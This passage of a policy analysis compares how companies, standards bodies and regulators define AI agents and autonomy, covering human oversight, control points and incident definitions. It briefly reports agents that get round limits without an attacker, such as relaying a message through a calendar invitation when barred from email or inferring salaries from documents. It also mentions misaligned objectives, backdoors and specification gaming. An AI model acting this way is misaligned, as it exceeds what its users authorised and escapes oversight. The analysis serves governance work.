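The words "limited direct supervision" cause a different problem, because supervision is something people do. Suppose the coding agent needs thirty commands to repair a fault in a shop's payment software. In one shop, the scaffold waits for a programmer to click "approve" before each command. In another, with the same model, tools and task, the programmer has turned this setting off and comes back later to a finished repair.

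Three of the four components are the same too. Independent execution may differ, depending on what "can" means in its definition. If it refers to ability, both agents score the same, because the supervised one could also have finished the job alone. A rule based on that score would treat the two shops alike, although the agent can change live software without anyone looking in only one of them. If "can" refers to the supervision the agent actually gets, the second agent scores higher. But then the score describes the shop's arrangements, so the shop can change the score with one click.

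The self-driving car in OpenAI's example fits the first reading, while "limited direct supervision" more naturally suggests the second. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by treating autonomy as a developer's design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

Even the second reading can mislead, because approval may be a formality. Shavit and colleagues warn that users who have to approve many actions have less time to think about each one, and they ask how to keep users from approving actions without proper review. A programmer who approves thirty commands in two minutes spends an average of four seconds on each, so the agent gets very little supervision in practice even though it is formally under direct supervision.

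The causal test, which checks whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions come to have different effects, gives the same result in both shops. If someone swapped the effects of the "release" and "preview" commands and updated the documentation, a capable model would ask for the other command whether or not a person had to confirm it. Requiring approval lets a person stop a bad action but doesn't change how the system chooses its actions. A regulator has reason to care about both who can stop an action and how the system chooses it, but a single score for agenticness combines the two.

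### Two research lists

None of OpenAI's four components grades how much a system affects the world. Two lists by academic and industry researchers do include this.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also treats agency as a matter of degree. It names four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained for a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far into the future.

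Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does these steps itself, and the user no longer decides which papers matter.

Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy more sharply than OpenAI does. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without agency. The refund workflow is similar because, although it pays customers directly, its programmers specified nearly everything about how it does so. The recommender looks much more agentic on this list than on OpenAI's. Its narrow goal lowers its score for goal complexity, but it acts directly on millions of people, and nobody specifies how it should keep them watching. Chan and colleagues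 point out that even a simple predictive algorithm can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further towards measurement by grading autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from zero to five. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. An agent with intermediate influence scores two in a simulation, three if it works through people and four if it acts on physical objects.

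They do not add the four grades together. A Waymo self-driving car gets four for efficacy and two for generality, while ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 without tools gets two for efficacy and three for generality. Neither is more agentic overall, so a rule would have to specify which grades matter for its purpose.

The efficacy scale has a gap where many of today's agents operate. When the coding agent changes live payment software, it doesn't act through a person, but it doesn't act on a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a three because it acts mainly through people but can also act more directly through other software. That grade seems too low for an agent that could charge thousands of customers twice. The scale does distinguish the coding agent in the shop from the same agent in its developer's tests, where the environment is simulated. Under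 OpenAI's components, both would score the same if the tasks and supervision were alike.

| What the list covers | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system has a goal | Assumed | Goal-directedness | Lowest level of goal complexity |
| Difficulty of the goal | Goal complexity | Long-term planning, in part | Goal complexity |
| Range of tasks and settings | Goal complexity and environmental complexity | Not covered | Generality |
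| Freedom to choose the method | Adaptability, in part | Underspecification | Autonomy, in part |
| Human involvement | Independent execution | Directness of impact | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | Not covered | Directness of impact, in part | Efficacy |

### OpenAI's later definitions

In its guides for customers, OpenAI has replaced the scale with definitions that sort systems into agents and non-agents. *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf. The language model has to control the workflow by deciding what to do next, recognising when the job is done, and picking tools according to the current state of the work. The guide excludes applications that contain a model but don't give it this control, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers.

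OpenAI's *Building agents*, a developer page that the company has updated for its 2026 models, is more permissive. It defines an agent as an AI system that has instructions, guardrails and access to tools, and uses those tools to act for the user. A chatbot that answers questions doesn't qualify, but a system connected to other systems that acts on the user's input does.

The refund workflow isn't an agent under the practical guide, because its model only sorts complaints and doesn't control the sequence of steps. It probably is one under the developer page, because it is connected to a payment system and acts on what the customer writes. OpenAI's product names don't settle whether it is an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a product that lets teams turn their repeatable workflows into shared agents. One of the patterns in OpenAI's *Workspace agents*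 is triage, in which the system reviews incoming items, categorizes them and routes them to the right next step. The refund workflow does much the same, and the difference is whether a model or a programmer decided on the steps.

Both definitions also make guardrails part of what an agent is. So does OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, which says an agent plans, decides and acts independently within guardrails that humans have set. This is sensible advice to a customer, but in a statute these definitions would exclude a system built without any guardrails, which is probably the first system a regulator would want to cover.

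### Anthropic's line between workflows and agents

In its December 2024 post for developers, Anthropic uses "agentic systems" as the broad term for both fixed workflows and agents. It reserves "agent" for systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", typically by using tools in a loop based on feedback from their environment.

The refund workflow matches a pattern that Anthropic calls routing, in which a model classifies an input and the code sends it down the corresponding path. Anthropic's example is sorting customer-service queries, including refund requests. The same post lists customer support as a promising use for agents, which might look up an order and issue a refund. A customer couldn't tell which kind of system had handled a complaint without looking at the code.

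Two of the patterns that Anthropic classes as workflows are hard to distinguish from agents. In the first, a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. The programmer doesn't define the parts in advance, and the central model seems to direct much of the process. Anthropic's examples include coding products that make complex changes to many files. In the second, one model writes a draft and another criticises it in a loop. Anyone who treats a loop as the mark of an agent, as Osmond and Jego do, might classify this pattern differently.

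Reading the code could settle many of these cases without running the product. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring autonomy from the code that coordinates an AI system, using attributes of the system's impact and oversight. They demonstrated the approach on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for agents. The method requires access to the code, which regulators often lack.

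By March 2026, Anthropic was using a looser definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked companies how to secure AI agents, and Anthropic (2026) replied that the term has no rigorous, settled definition and that "in some ways, this is a healthy sign". In the reply, it described agents as AI systems that can choose and take actions, using outside tools and services to accomplish a user's goals. This includes conversational assistants that run code, which are hard to classify under the earlier scheme without knowing how they were built.

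### What Anthropic's usage study measured

A month before, Anthropic had published a third definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents. It defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The researchers chose this definition partly because they could apply it to their data. Anthropic can see when a customer's software prompts its model Claude to use a tool, but it can't reliably link separate requests into one session, and it knows little about how customers have built their systems. It therefore couldn't apply its own distinction between workflows and agents to most customers. Under the study's definition, a fixed workflow counts as an agent if its model makes a tool call.

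The researchers used two sources. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. The sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

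Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

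People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. It asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, so the two shops in the earlier example could both be using it. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also have had harder tasks that needed more correction.

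In the sample from the developer interface, 80 per cent of tool calls came from systems that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common for highly complex tasks, where it might matter more, than for the simplest ones (67 per cent of calls compared with 87 per cent). Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is about 8,000 in the sample.

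Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to live web applications, which is close to what the coding agent does in the shop, got 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency got 2.2 and 7.7. The levels had no fixed criteria, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for setting a threshold. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and they believe many of the riskiest actions were tests. The last two of the six test systems would therefore have looked the same in this data.

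These numbers measure how the model is used, not a property of the model itself. Anthropic's researchers likewise call autonomy a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. The length of a turn, for example, depends partly on how fast the model produces text, and Anthropic offers a mode in which the same model does so 2.5 times faster. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 18 minutes in that mode, and the agent would seem much less autonomous after doing the same work.

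The figures also don't show how agents in general behave. They cover one company's models over a few months, and nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering. A coding job with 200 tool calls was also 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as a booking with one. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but these cover only one product.

### How close the definitions come to counterfactual adaptation

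OpenAI's adaptability concerns new circumstances, whereas the counterfactual adaptation required by the causal test concerns new consequences of the system's own actions. A better language model would make the refund workflow more adaptable, because it could sort complaints that no programmer had foreseen, but the workflow would still fail the causal test because its steps are fixed. Conversely, a recommender that its developer retrains every night adjusts to whatever users now respond to, so it passes the causal test if the retraining counts as part of the system. It could still make poor recommendations after an unprecedented news event until the next retraining.

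Another sentence in OpenAI's white paper comes closer to requiring adaptation. Shavit and colleagues write that agentic systems take actions which "consistently contribute towards achieving goals", without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. In a changing world, a system can do that only if it detects when an action has stopped working and tries something else. If "consistently" covers changed conditions, the sentence requires something like counterfactual adaptation. But the word could mean only that the system usually succeeds in the conditions it was built for, in which case a rigid program that happened to work would qualify.

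Under Anthropic's 2024 distinction, an agent has the means to adapt. A coding agent that reads the results of each command can discover that "release" no longer publishes anything. But the distinction depends on who chooses the next step, so a model that chose every step would count as an agent even if it ignored the results. Conversely, a model that starts to mark broken kettles as late deliveries passes the causal test, but Anthropic would still call the system around it a workflow.

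Both companies come closest to a formal criterion of agency in their guides for business customers. OpenAI writes that agents adapt mid-task to information they encounter, and Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes them as adapting to intermediate results and feedback from the environment. Neither passage includes a test, but an assessor could easily devise one by making a tool fail halfway through a job and watching whether the system tries another route. A coding agent would probably look for another route, while a refund workflow would do whatever its programmers had written for that case.

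Both companies mostly assume an answer to the question of whose goal counts. Shavit and colleagues assume that an agentic system can be modeled as having goals, and they generally have in mind goals that humans have set. Anthropic's NIST definition refers to goals pursued on behalf of a user. These assumptions suit a coding assistant but suit the recommender poorly, since the platform chose its goal and the user may not share it. They also leave unclear how to treat a system that pursues something nobody asked for.

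Of these definitions, only the one in OpenAI's white paper treats agency as a matter of degree, and the paper gives no way to calculate the degree. It is more helpful on the boundary of the system, because it distinguishes the company that develops the model, the company that builds and runs a product on it, and the user. In one of its examples, an assistant that should have bought ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the product could have required approval, and the user could have refused to delegate purchases. The white paper leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. Anthropic's definitions do not separate these parties, although Anthropic's study treats all three as contributing to autonomy.

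For the six test systems, the definitions that give a yes or no produce these results:

| Test system | OpenAI's practical guide | OpenAI's developer page | Anthropic's 2024 post | Anthropic's usage study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Chat assistant without tools | No | No | No | No |
| Recommender | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Refund workflow | No | Probably yes | No, a workflow | Yes, if the payment code counts as the system's tool |
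| Coding agent on live systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same coding agent in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The refund workflow is the only system on which they clearly disagree. All four probably exclude the recommender, though it has a stronger case for being an agent than the workflow does under Chan and colleagues' list. The same is true under the causal test if the recommender's training is included.

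### Should the term stay loose?

Anthropic argues for patience because developers are still trying out very different designs. Some agents browse the web, some write code, and some coordinate other agents, and different security controls make sense for each. Detailed government rules written now might lock in one design before anyone knows which works best. Anthropic's own study gives some support to this argument. By February 2026 there were systems of several agents that worked for hours, whereas a year earlier many of the most sophisticated agents ran as a single conversation, so a definition modelled on the earlier kind would have become outdated.

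Many other companies also want flexibility. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, summarises the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received. Trade associations generally asked for voluntary guidance without prescribed methods. Wallsten and Oh Lam partly share the worry about lock-in. For instance, if NIST chose one company's method for giving agents verifiable identities, every other company would have to build around it.

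Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that voluntary guidance may not stay voluntary. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers may write it into their requirements. They make this point about competition, but it applies equally to definitions. People could end up settling disputes with a loose definition that no one drafted for that purpose.

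Loose terms also make findings hard to compare. Anthropic's figure of 73 per cent for human involvement is based on every system that calls a tool. The figure might be quite different if it covered only systems in which the model directs the work, and nobody outside the company could say how different. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument elsewhere in its submission to NIST. It asks the agency to develop clear terms for the ways in which agents fail, because measurement and standards are difficult to build without them. It thinks NIST's existing definition of a security incident misses some of these failures. A company that sells agents also benefits commercially when it can decide for each product whether the word "agent" applies.

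Anthropic's case is stronger against prescriptive duties than against a clear definition. A rule that requires human approval of every action dictates part of a system's design, and Anthropic has some evidence that experienced users prefer to supervise in other ways. A definition that covers any AI system able to change files, accounts or payments without a person carrying out the change constrains design very little, since it would apply equally to a single coding agent and to a team of fifty agents. It would also cover the refund workflow, so the people writing the rule would have to decide whether that was a mistake or whether software that pays out money should have the same duties regardless of who wrote its steps.

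## Standards bodies: ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST

Standards bodies write definitions for others to reuse, for example in laws and contracts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define an AI agent so broadly that a thermostat qualifies. The US agency NIST has a much narrower definition. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting AI standards that have no category for agents.

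### ISO/IEC's definition and the thermostat

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), gives engineers, lawyers and other standards committees a shared vocabulary for AI. It defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to ...". In the standard, a system is automated if it works without human intervention "under specified conditions".

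A thermostat fits this definition almost word for word. It senses the temperature, responds to it and switches the heating without anyone's help. The only doubtful phrase is "its goals", because a person chose the set point. The standard's list of AI terms doesn't define "goal", but its introduction says that words such as "learning" and "decisions" describe systems that can simulate these traits in a rudimentary way. If "goals" is meant in a similarly limited sense, keeping a room at 20 degrees is a goal.

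The "AI" in "AI agent" doesn't exclude the thermostat either, because the definition refers to an "entity", not an AI system. Even if it required an AI system, a thermostat would arguably qualify, since the standard's definition of an AI system covers engineered systems that produce outputs such as decisions for objectives that humans have set.

Computer scientists have long used "agent" this broadly. The older literature that *Defining AI Agents* surveys includes reactive agents, which have no internal picture of their surroundings and follow condition-action rules such as "If it is too cold, start heating". The survey also reports the common objection that purely reactive agents cannot adapt, because they can act only in situations that someone considered in advance. A definition that covers them therefore can't require adaptation. ISO/IEC's "responds" means only that the system's outputs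 depend on its inputs. The causal test requires the system's behaviour to depend on what its actions bring about, and a thermostat by itself fails that test.

The other test systems also qualify, though two of them are debatable. The recommender senses what users watch and acts by choosing what they see next. The refund workflow reads complaints and pays customers. The chat assistant qualifies only if writing a reply is an action. A note to the standard's definition of "task" suggests that it is, since the note allows for cognitive actions and gives translation as an example.

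The coding agent easily qualifies when it works alone. If it needs a programmer's approval before every command, it arguably doesn't function without human intervention, though the phrase "under specified conditions" probably covers this case because the agent works alone between approvals. Still, a thermostat fits this definition of an AI agent more clearly than a closely supervised coding agent does.

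ISO/IEC 22989 contains a term that could narrow the definition. It defines planning as computation that composes a workflow from a set of actions to reach a specified goal. If an AI agent also had to plan in this sense, the definition would exclude the thermostat, and also the refund workflow, since its programmers composed it. It would still include the coding agent. It would probably exclude the recommender if the recommender chose one item at a time, whatever its long-term effect on users.

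Other bodies have already borrowed the broad wording. oneM2M, a partnership of standards organisations that deals with connected devices, quotes it at the start of a passage on agentic AI. The passage then describes a much narrower class of systems, which use foundation models to break complex problems into steps and call software functions. It adds that these models have no direct access to real-time information, and that agents do not automatically receive sensor readings. Such an agent can "sense" its environment only through the tools and data connected to it. Readers of that report will understand which systems it covers, but a court with only the quoted sentence would have no basis for excluding the thermostat.

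### Automation and autonomy

ISO/IEC 22989 also has a table that ranks systems by how much they depend on outside control. In simplified wording, its levels are:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| No automation | An operator fully controls the system |
| Assistance | The system helps an operator |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but control stays outside the system |
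| Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific performance while someone or something else is ready to take over |
| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain of use with no outside control or oversight |

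The names in ISO/IEC's table resemble those that SAE, an engineering body, uses for self-driving cars. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes SAE's scale, which also runs from no automation to full automation. ISO/IEC's table places autonomy above full automation. *Autonomous Systems* classifies a thermostat as an automated agent but not an autonomous one, because its goals are fixed. ISO/IEC's table leads to the same classification.

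The thermostat nevertheless ranks high, at full automation, because it performs its whole mission, keeping a room warm, without help. A coding agent that asks for approval before each command ranks well below it. The table measures how much outside control a system operates under, not how difficult its mission is or how much damage it could do.

Today's AI agents do not reach ISO/IEC's top level. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses "full autonomy" to mean ISO/IEC's full automation, and regards a system that changes its own goals or domain of use as science fiction. If this is right, no product on the market is an "autonomous agent" in ISO/IEC's strict sense. NIST, however, describes AI agents as systems that take "autonomous actions". A supplier and a customer relying on different standards could therefore disagree about whether a product is autonomous, and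 each be correct under the standard they used.

The science-fiction label fits goals better than it fits domains of use. A coding agent that begins working in systems nobody meant it to touch has arguably changed its domain. The standard's wording equally supports the reading that the intended domain is the same and the agent has left it.

Some other definitions of autonomy are flawed because they include safety requirements. *Autonomous systems*, from the German research institute bidt, examines the EU's new machinery rules, under which a mobile machine's autonomous mode has to ensure all essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A machine that lost one of those functions would no longer count as autonomous, though it would be more natural to call it unsafe. OpenAI's customer guides have a similar flaw because they include guardrails in the definition of an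 agent.

Another approach grades the system's own properties. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. It borrows a six-level scale that starts with deterministic systems and rises through adaptable and cooperative ones to systems that modify or replicate themselves. Adaptability is closer to the formal criteria than the degree of human oversight is. But every level for non-deterministic systems also requires transparency, so the scale has no obvious place for a typical language model, whose output varies from run to run and whose workings are hard to inspect.

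A later specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), may be more helpful to someone writing a rule. It covers where an outsider can take control of a system, how control passes from one party to another, and the time and other resources this requires. The places where someone can intervene are called "control points". In the shop from the earlier example, the coding agent's approval prompt is a control point, and the time required includes how long the programmer needs to understand a command before approving it. An assessor could check this without first deciding whether the product is an agent.

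Under the specification, the controller can be an authorised human or another external agent. If a shop let a second AI model approve the coding agent's commands, the system would still have a controller, but no person would be reviewing the commands. A rule meant to guarantee human oversight would therefore have to require that the controller be human.

ISO and IEC are revising the 2022 vocabulary, which predates ChatGPT. Voting on *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) closed in November 2025. The draft would define "large language model", "prompt" and "foundation model", among other terms, but it adds no new definition of an agent. A standards catalogue lists March 2027 as the publication date for the European version. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, but its subject isn't in the public record.

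### The European drafts

At the European Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards, known as harmonised standards, to support the EU's AI Act. The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A standard turns such a requirement into specifications that engineers can follow and auditors can check. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

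Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a category that triggers duties, and Nannini and colleagues call this a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems instead of particular designs. Three of the drafts deal with subjects that matter especially for agents:

- **prEN 18228** covers risk management, including for systems that act with little supervision.
- **prEN 18229-1** covers logging, transparency and human oversight. These become harder when a system takes many steps between one human decision and the next.
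- **prEN 18282** covers cybersecurity, which for an agent includes the question of which tools and data it can use.

Most of these texts were still confidential in early 2026. Only the standard on quality management, prEN 18286, had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can read and comment on a draft. The three working drafts listed above had not reached that stage, so only their subjects, not their clauses, were public. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the fourth quarter of 2026. To save time, they decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

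Nannini and colleagues therefore argue from the Act itself. It requires high-risk systems to be secure, so they reason that a standard for systems that call tools has to deal with the privileges those tools give. They think developers should enforce limits on these privileges outside the generative model. For the coding agent, this could mean withholding the password to the customer database, rather than giving the agent the password and telling it not to use it. This is sensible engineering, and the cybersecurity standard will probably cover it, but it is their inference from the Act and not a report of what the draft says.

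One clear advantage of having no category for agents is that a supplier can't escape the standards by calling its product a workflow, because they apply to AI systems of every design. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to spend less effort on classifying a product's architecture and more on listing all its external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Most entries on that list would be identical for the refund workflow and a refund agent that pay the same customers through the same software.

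The disadvantage is that nothing requires the drafters to address problems that only agents have. According to Nannini and colleagues, the think tank The Future Society concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues also note that security researchers published detailed lists of attacks on agents after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and that the working drafts of January 2026 did not yet reflect them. Defining "agent" would not have solved this timing problem, because the drafters would still have needed the newer evidence.

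### NIST's request for information

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives a much narrower definition. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the request on 8 January to ask companies and researchers how to secure what it calls AI agent systems. It defines these as consisting of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The request also describes them as able to plan and to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments.

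CAISI then limited the request to systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots and document-search systems that are not "orchestrated to act autonomously", as well as the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, unless a comment showed how these were directly relevant to the security of agents.

For the six test systems, the two definitions produce very different results:

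| Test system | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST's request |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Chat assistant without tools | Arguably | No |
| Recommender | Yes | No |
| Refund workflow | Yes | Probably not |
| Coding agent on live systems | Yes | Yes |
| Same coding agent in tests | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear how to classify the refund workflow because the request doesn't define "discretionary". The workflow contains a generative model and makes payments that last, but the model only sorts complaints. It seems more natural to say that the model has no tools and the surrounding code makes the payment, though one could say the model has discretion to pay if sorting a complaint as "faulty goods" always produces a refund.

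The coding agent that its developer is testing has the required parts and can make persistent changes, at least to the files it works on. CAISI also asks respondents how risks differ between internal and external deployment, so it evidently did not mean to limit the request to products on the market.

The recommender is the clearest case in which NIST's definition and a formal criterion conflict. A typical recommender trained by reinforcement learning ranks existing videos or articles. It has no generative model and no scaffold that gives it tools, so it falls outside NIST's definition regardless of its effects on users. Under the causal test, however, it can count as an agent if its training is included. It may also have lasting effects outside itself by changing what millions of people want to watch.

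The exclusion was reasonable for this request, because CAISI wanted comments on how attackers hijack systems that read outside text and use tools, and recommenders raise different security problems. It would matter more if someone copied the definition into a rule about manipulation or loss of human control. It would also matter if developers began building powerful agents from non-generative models, because the definition specifies a technology as well as a kind of behaviour.

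The external-state limit can also exclude systems that raise security problems. For example, a research assistant that can search a company's files but can't change anything might reveal trade secrets to an unauthorized user. Because it makes no persistent changes, it is outside the scope of the request on a strict reading. Permission to save a single note in a file outside the system would bring it within scope.

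In other respects NIST's approach is useful to someone drafting a rule. It counts the model and its scaffold as one system, whereas most of the companies' definitions leave the system's boundary unclear. A company therefore couldn't avoid the definition by pointing out that the model alone only produces text. An inspector could also check for most of the parts by reading a product's documentation. However, the definition doesn't include degrees of agency or a goal, and it doesn't require the system to adapt when its actions have different effects. "Planning" and "discretionary" suggest something close to adaptation, but a system that plans badly and ignores the results of its actions could still qualify.

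### The responses and the standards initiative

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also broadly agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that the government offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The abstract doesn't list a common definition of an agent among the main findings or requests.

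NIST could meet many of the commenters' requests by extending its existing documents to agents. Companies already know those documents, so this would probably be quicker than writing new ones, but it would carry over any assumptions in the old definitions that don't suit agents.

While the request was open, CAISI launched a broader programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026) refers to agents simply as AI "capable of autonomous actions". The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, open for comment until 2 April. CAISI also planned meetings from April on what prevents particular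 sectors from adopting AI.

The work on identity will probably force NIST to be more precise about what counts as one agent. The January request allows a single AI agent system to contain several sub-agents. If a bank receives a payment instruction from one of fifty sub-agents, it has to know whether that sub-agent has its own identity and permissions or shares those of the whole system. The companies that run such systems will need to know too, because revoking a shared permission would stop all fifty.

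### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic argued in its response that NIST's existing documents have no term for some of the harm that agents can do. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident goes back to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It centres on events that, "without lawful authority", jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. NIST's guide to handling incidents illustrates it with seven examples, and each begins with an attacker. An agent can do damage when there is no attacker and it uses only the access that somebody gave it. Anthropic gives three examples:

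- A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either.
- An agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

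Anthropic argues that the agent in each case arguably acts with lawful authority because it stays within its permissions. The salary example may also involve no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, since the agent was allowed to read every document it used.

Anthropic finds the same gap elsewhere in NIST's publications. One covers attacks on machine-learning systems but not failures from design flaws, and another covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. The April 2024 draft of a third listed misaligned goals as a risk, but NIST removed the wording from the final version. Anthropic considers each choice reasonable for its document, but together they leave out an agent that works as built and still causes harm. The company wants clear terms for such failures but not a bright-line test, since the same action can be resourceful in one setting and unwelcome in another.

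In the calendar example, the agent finds another route to its goal when the first is blocked, which is the sort of adaptation the causal test is meant to detect. A refund workflow without email access would fail to send the message. Anthropic similarly observes that the ability to find paths the user did not spell out makes agents useful and also causes this kind of harm. An incident definition built around unauthorised access therefore works least well for harms caused by the trait that distinguishes agents from fixed workflows. The email example is different, because a fixed workflow that used a model to interpret instructions could make the same mistake.

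However, the gap is smaller than the argument suggests, because the 2014 statute's definition of an incident also includes any violation of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, even if nobody acted without lawful authority. An employer whose policy bars the agent from learning salaries by any means could treat the second-hand discovery as an incident. The same would apply to the calendar message if a policy barred the agent from sending messages. The deleted emails are harder to classify as an incident, since the user ordered a deletion and few policies forbid misreading an ambiguous sentence.

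"Lawful authority" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, but permission to edit calendar entries does not obviously include permission to use them as a substitute for email, just as a key to the stockroom doesn't entitle an employee to do whatever they like there. On a narrower view of what the user authorised, the calendar agent did exceed its authority, although the event would still have to jeopardise information or an information system to meet the definition.

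CAISI had also recognised part of the problem before Anthropic replied. The NIST request lists three kinds of risk from the models inside agents: attacks on them, backdoors deliberately placed in them, and uncompromised models whose own behaviour threatens security. As an example of the third, it gives models that "pursue misaligned objectives". It also mentions specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. The request therefore includes threats that involve neither an outside attacker nor a person misusing the system.

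But the request describes even this risk as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. That description would cover the deleted emails, because the user can no longer read them. It fits the calendar message poorly, because no information was stolen, corrupted or made unavailable. The request also invited comments only, and left the existing definition of an incident in force. A security team that follows NIST's incident guide would still look mainly for stolen passwords, malicious software and unusual network traffic, and an agent that edits a calendar with its own valid login would produce none of these.

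## Singapore's framework: limiting access and autonomy without a fixed definition

The calendar agent in Anthropic's example used only the permissions it was given, and Singapore's guidance is largely about choosing those permissions well. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

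### Common features in place of a definition

IMDA writes that "there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent". It says instead that agents usually have some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Because of "usually" and "some degree", a system can lack one of these features and still be an agent.

The framework focuses on agents built on generative models, though it acknowledges that other agents run on fixed rules or other kinds of neural network. Its focus therefore includes the coding agent but not the thermostat or the recommender. The refund workflow is a borderline case because its model makes only one decision and does no planning.

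The January version was slightly more definite. In it, IMDA described agentic AI systems as able to plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives. Version 1.5 describes them only as software systems made up of one or more agents.

Outside the framework, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) gave a short definition in a parliamentary answer. It described agentic AI systems as tools that can initiate and carry out actions such as sending emails or updating records. This definition does not mention planning or goals, and it would probably cover the refund workflow.

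The loose wording does little harm in the framework itself. No legal duty depends on whether a system is an agent, so a company with a borderline system can ignore the advice without breaking any rule, or follow it and lose some time.

### Action space and autonomy

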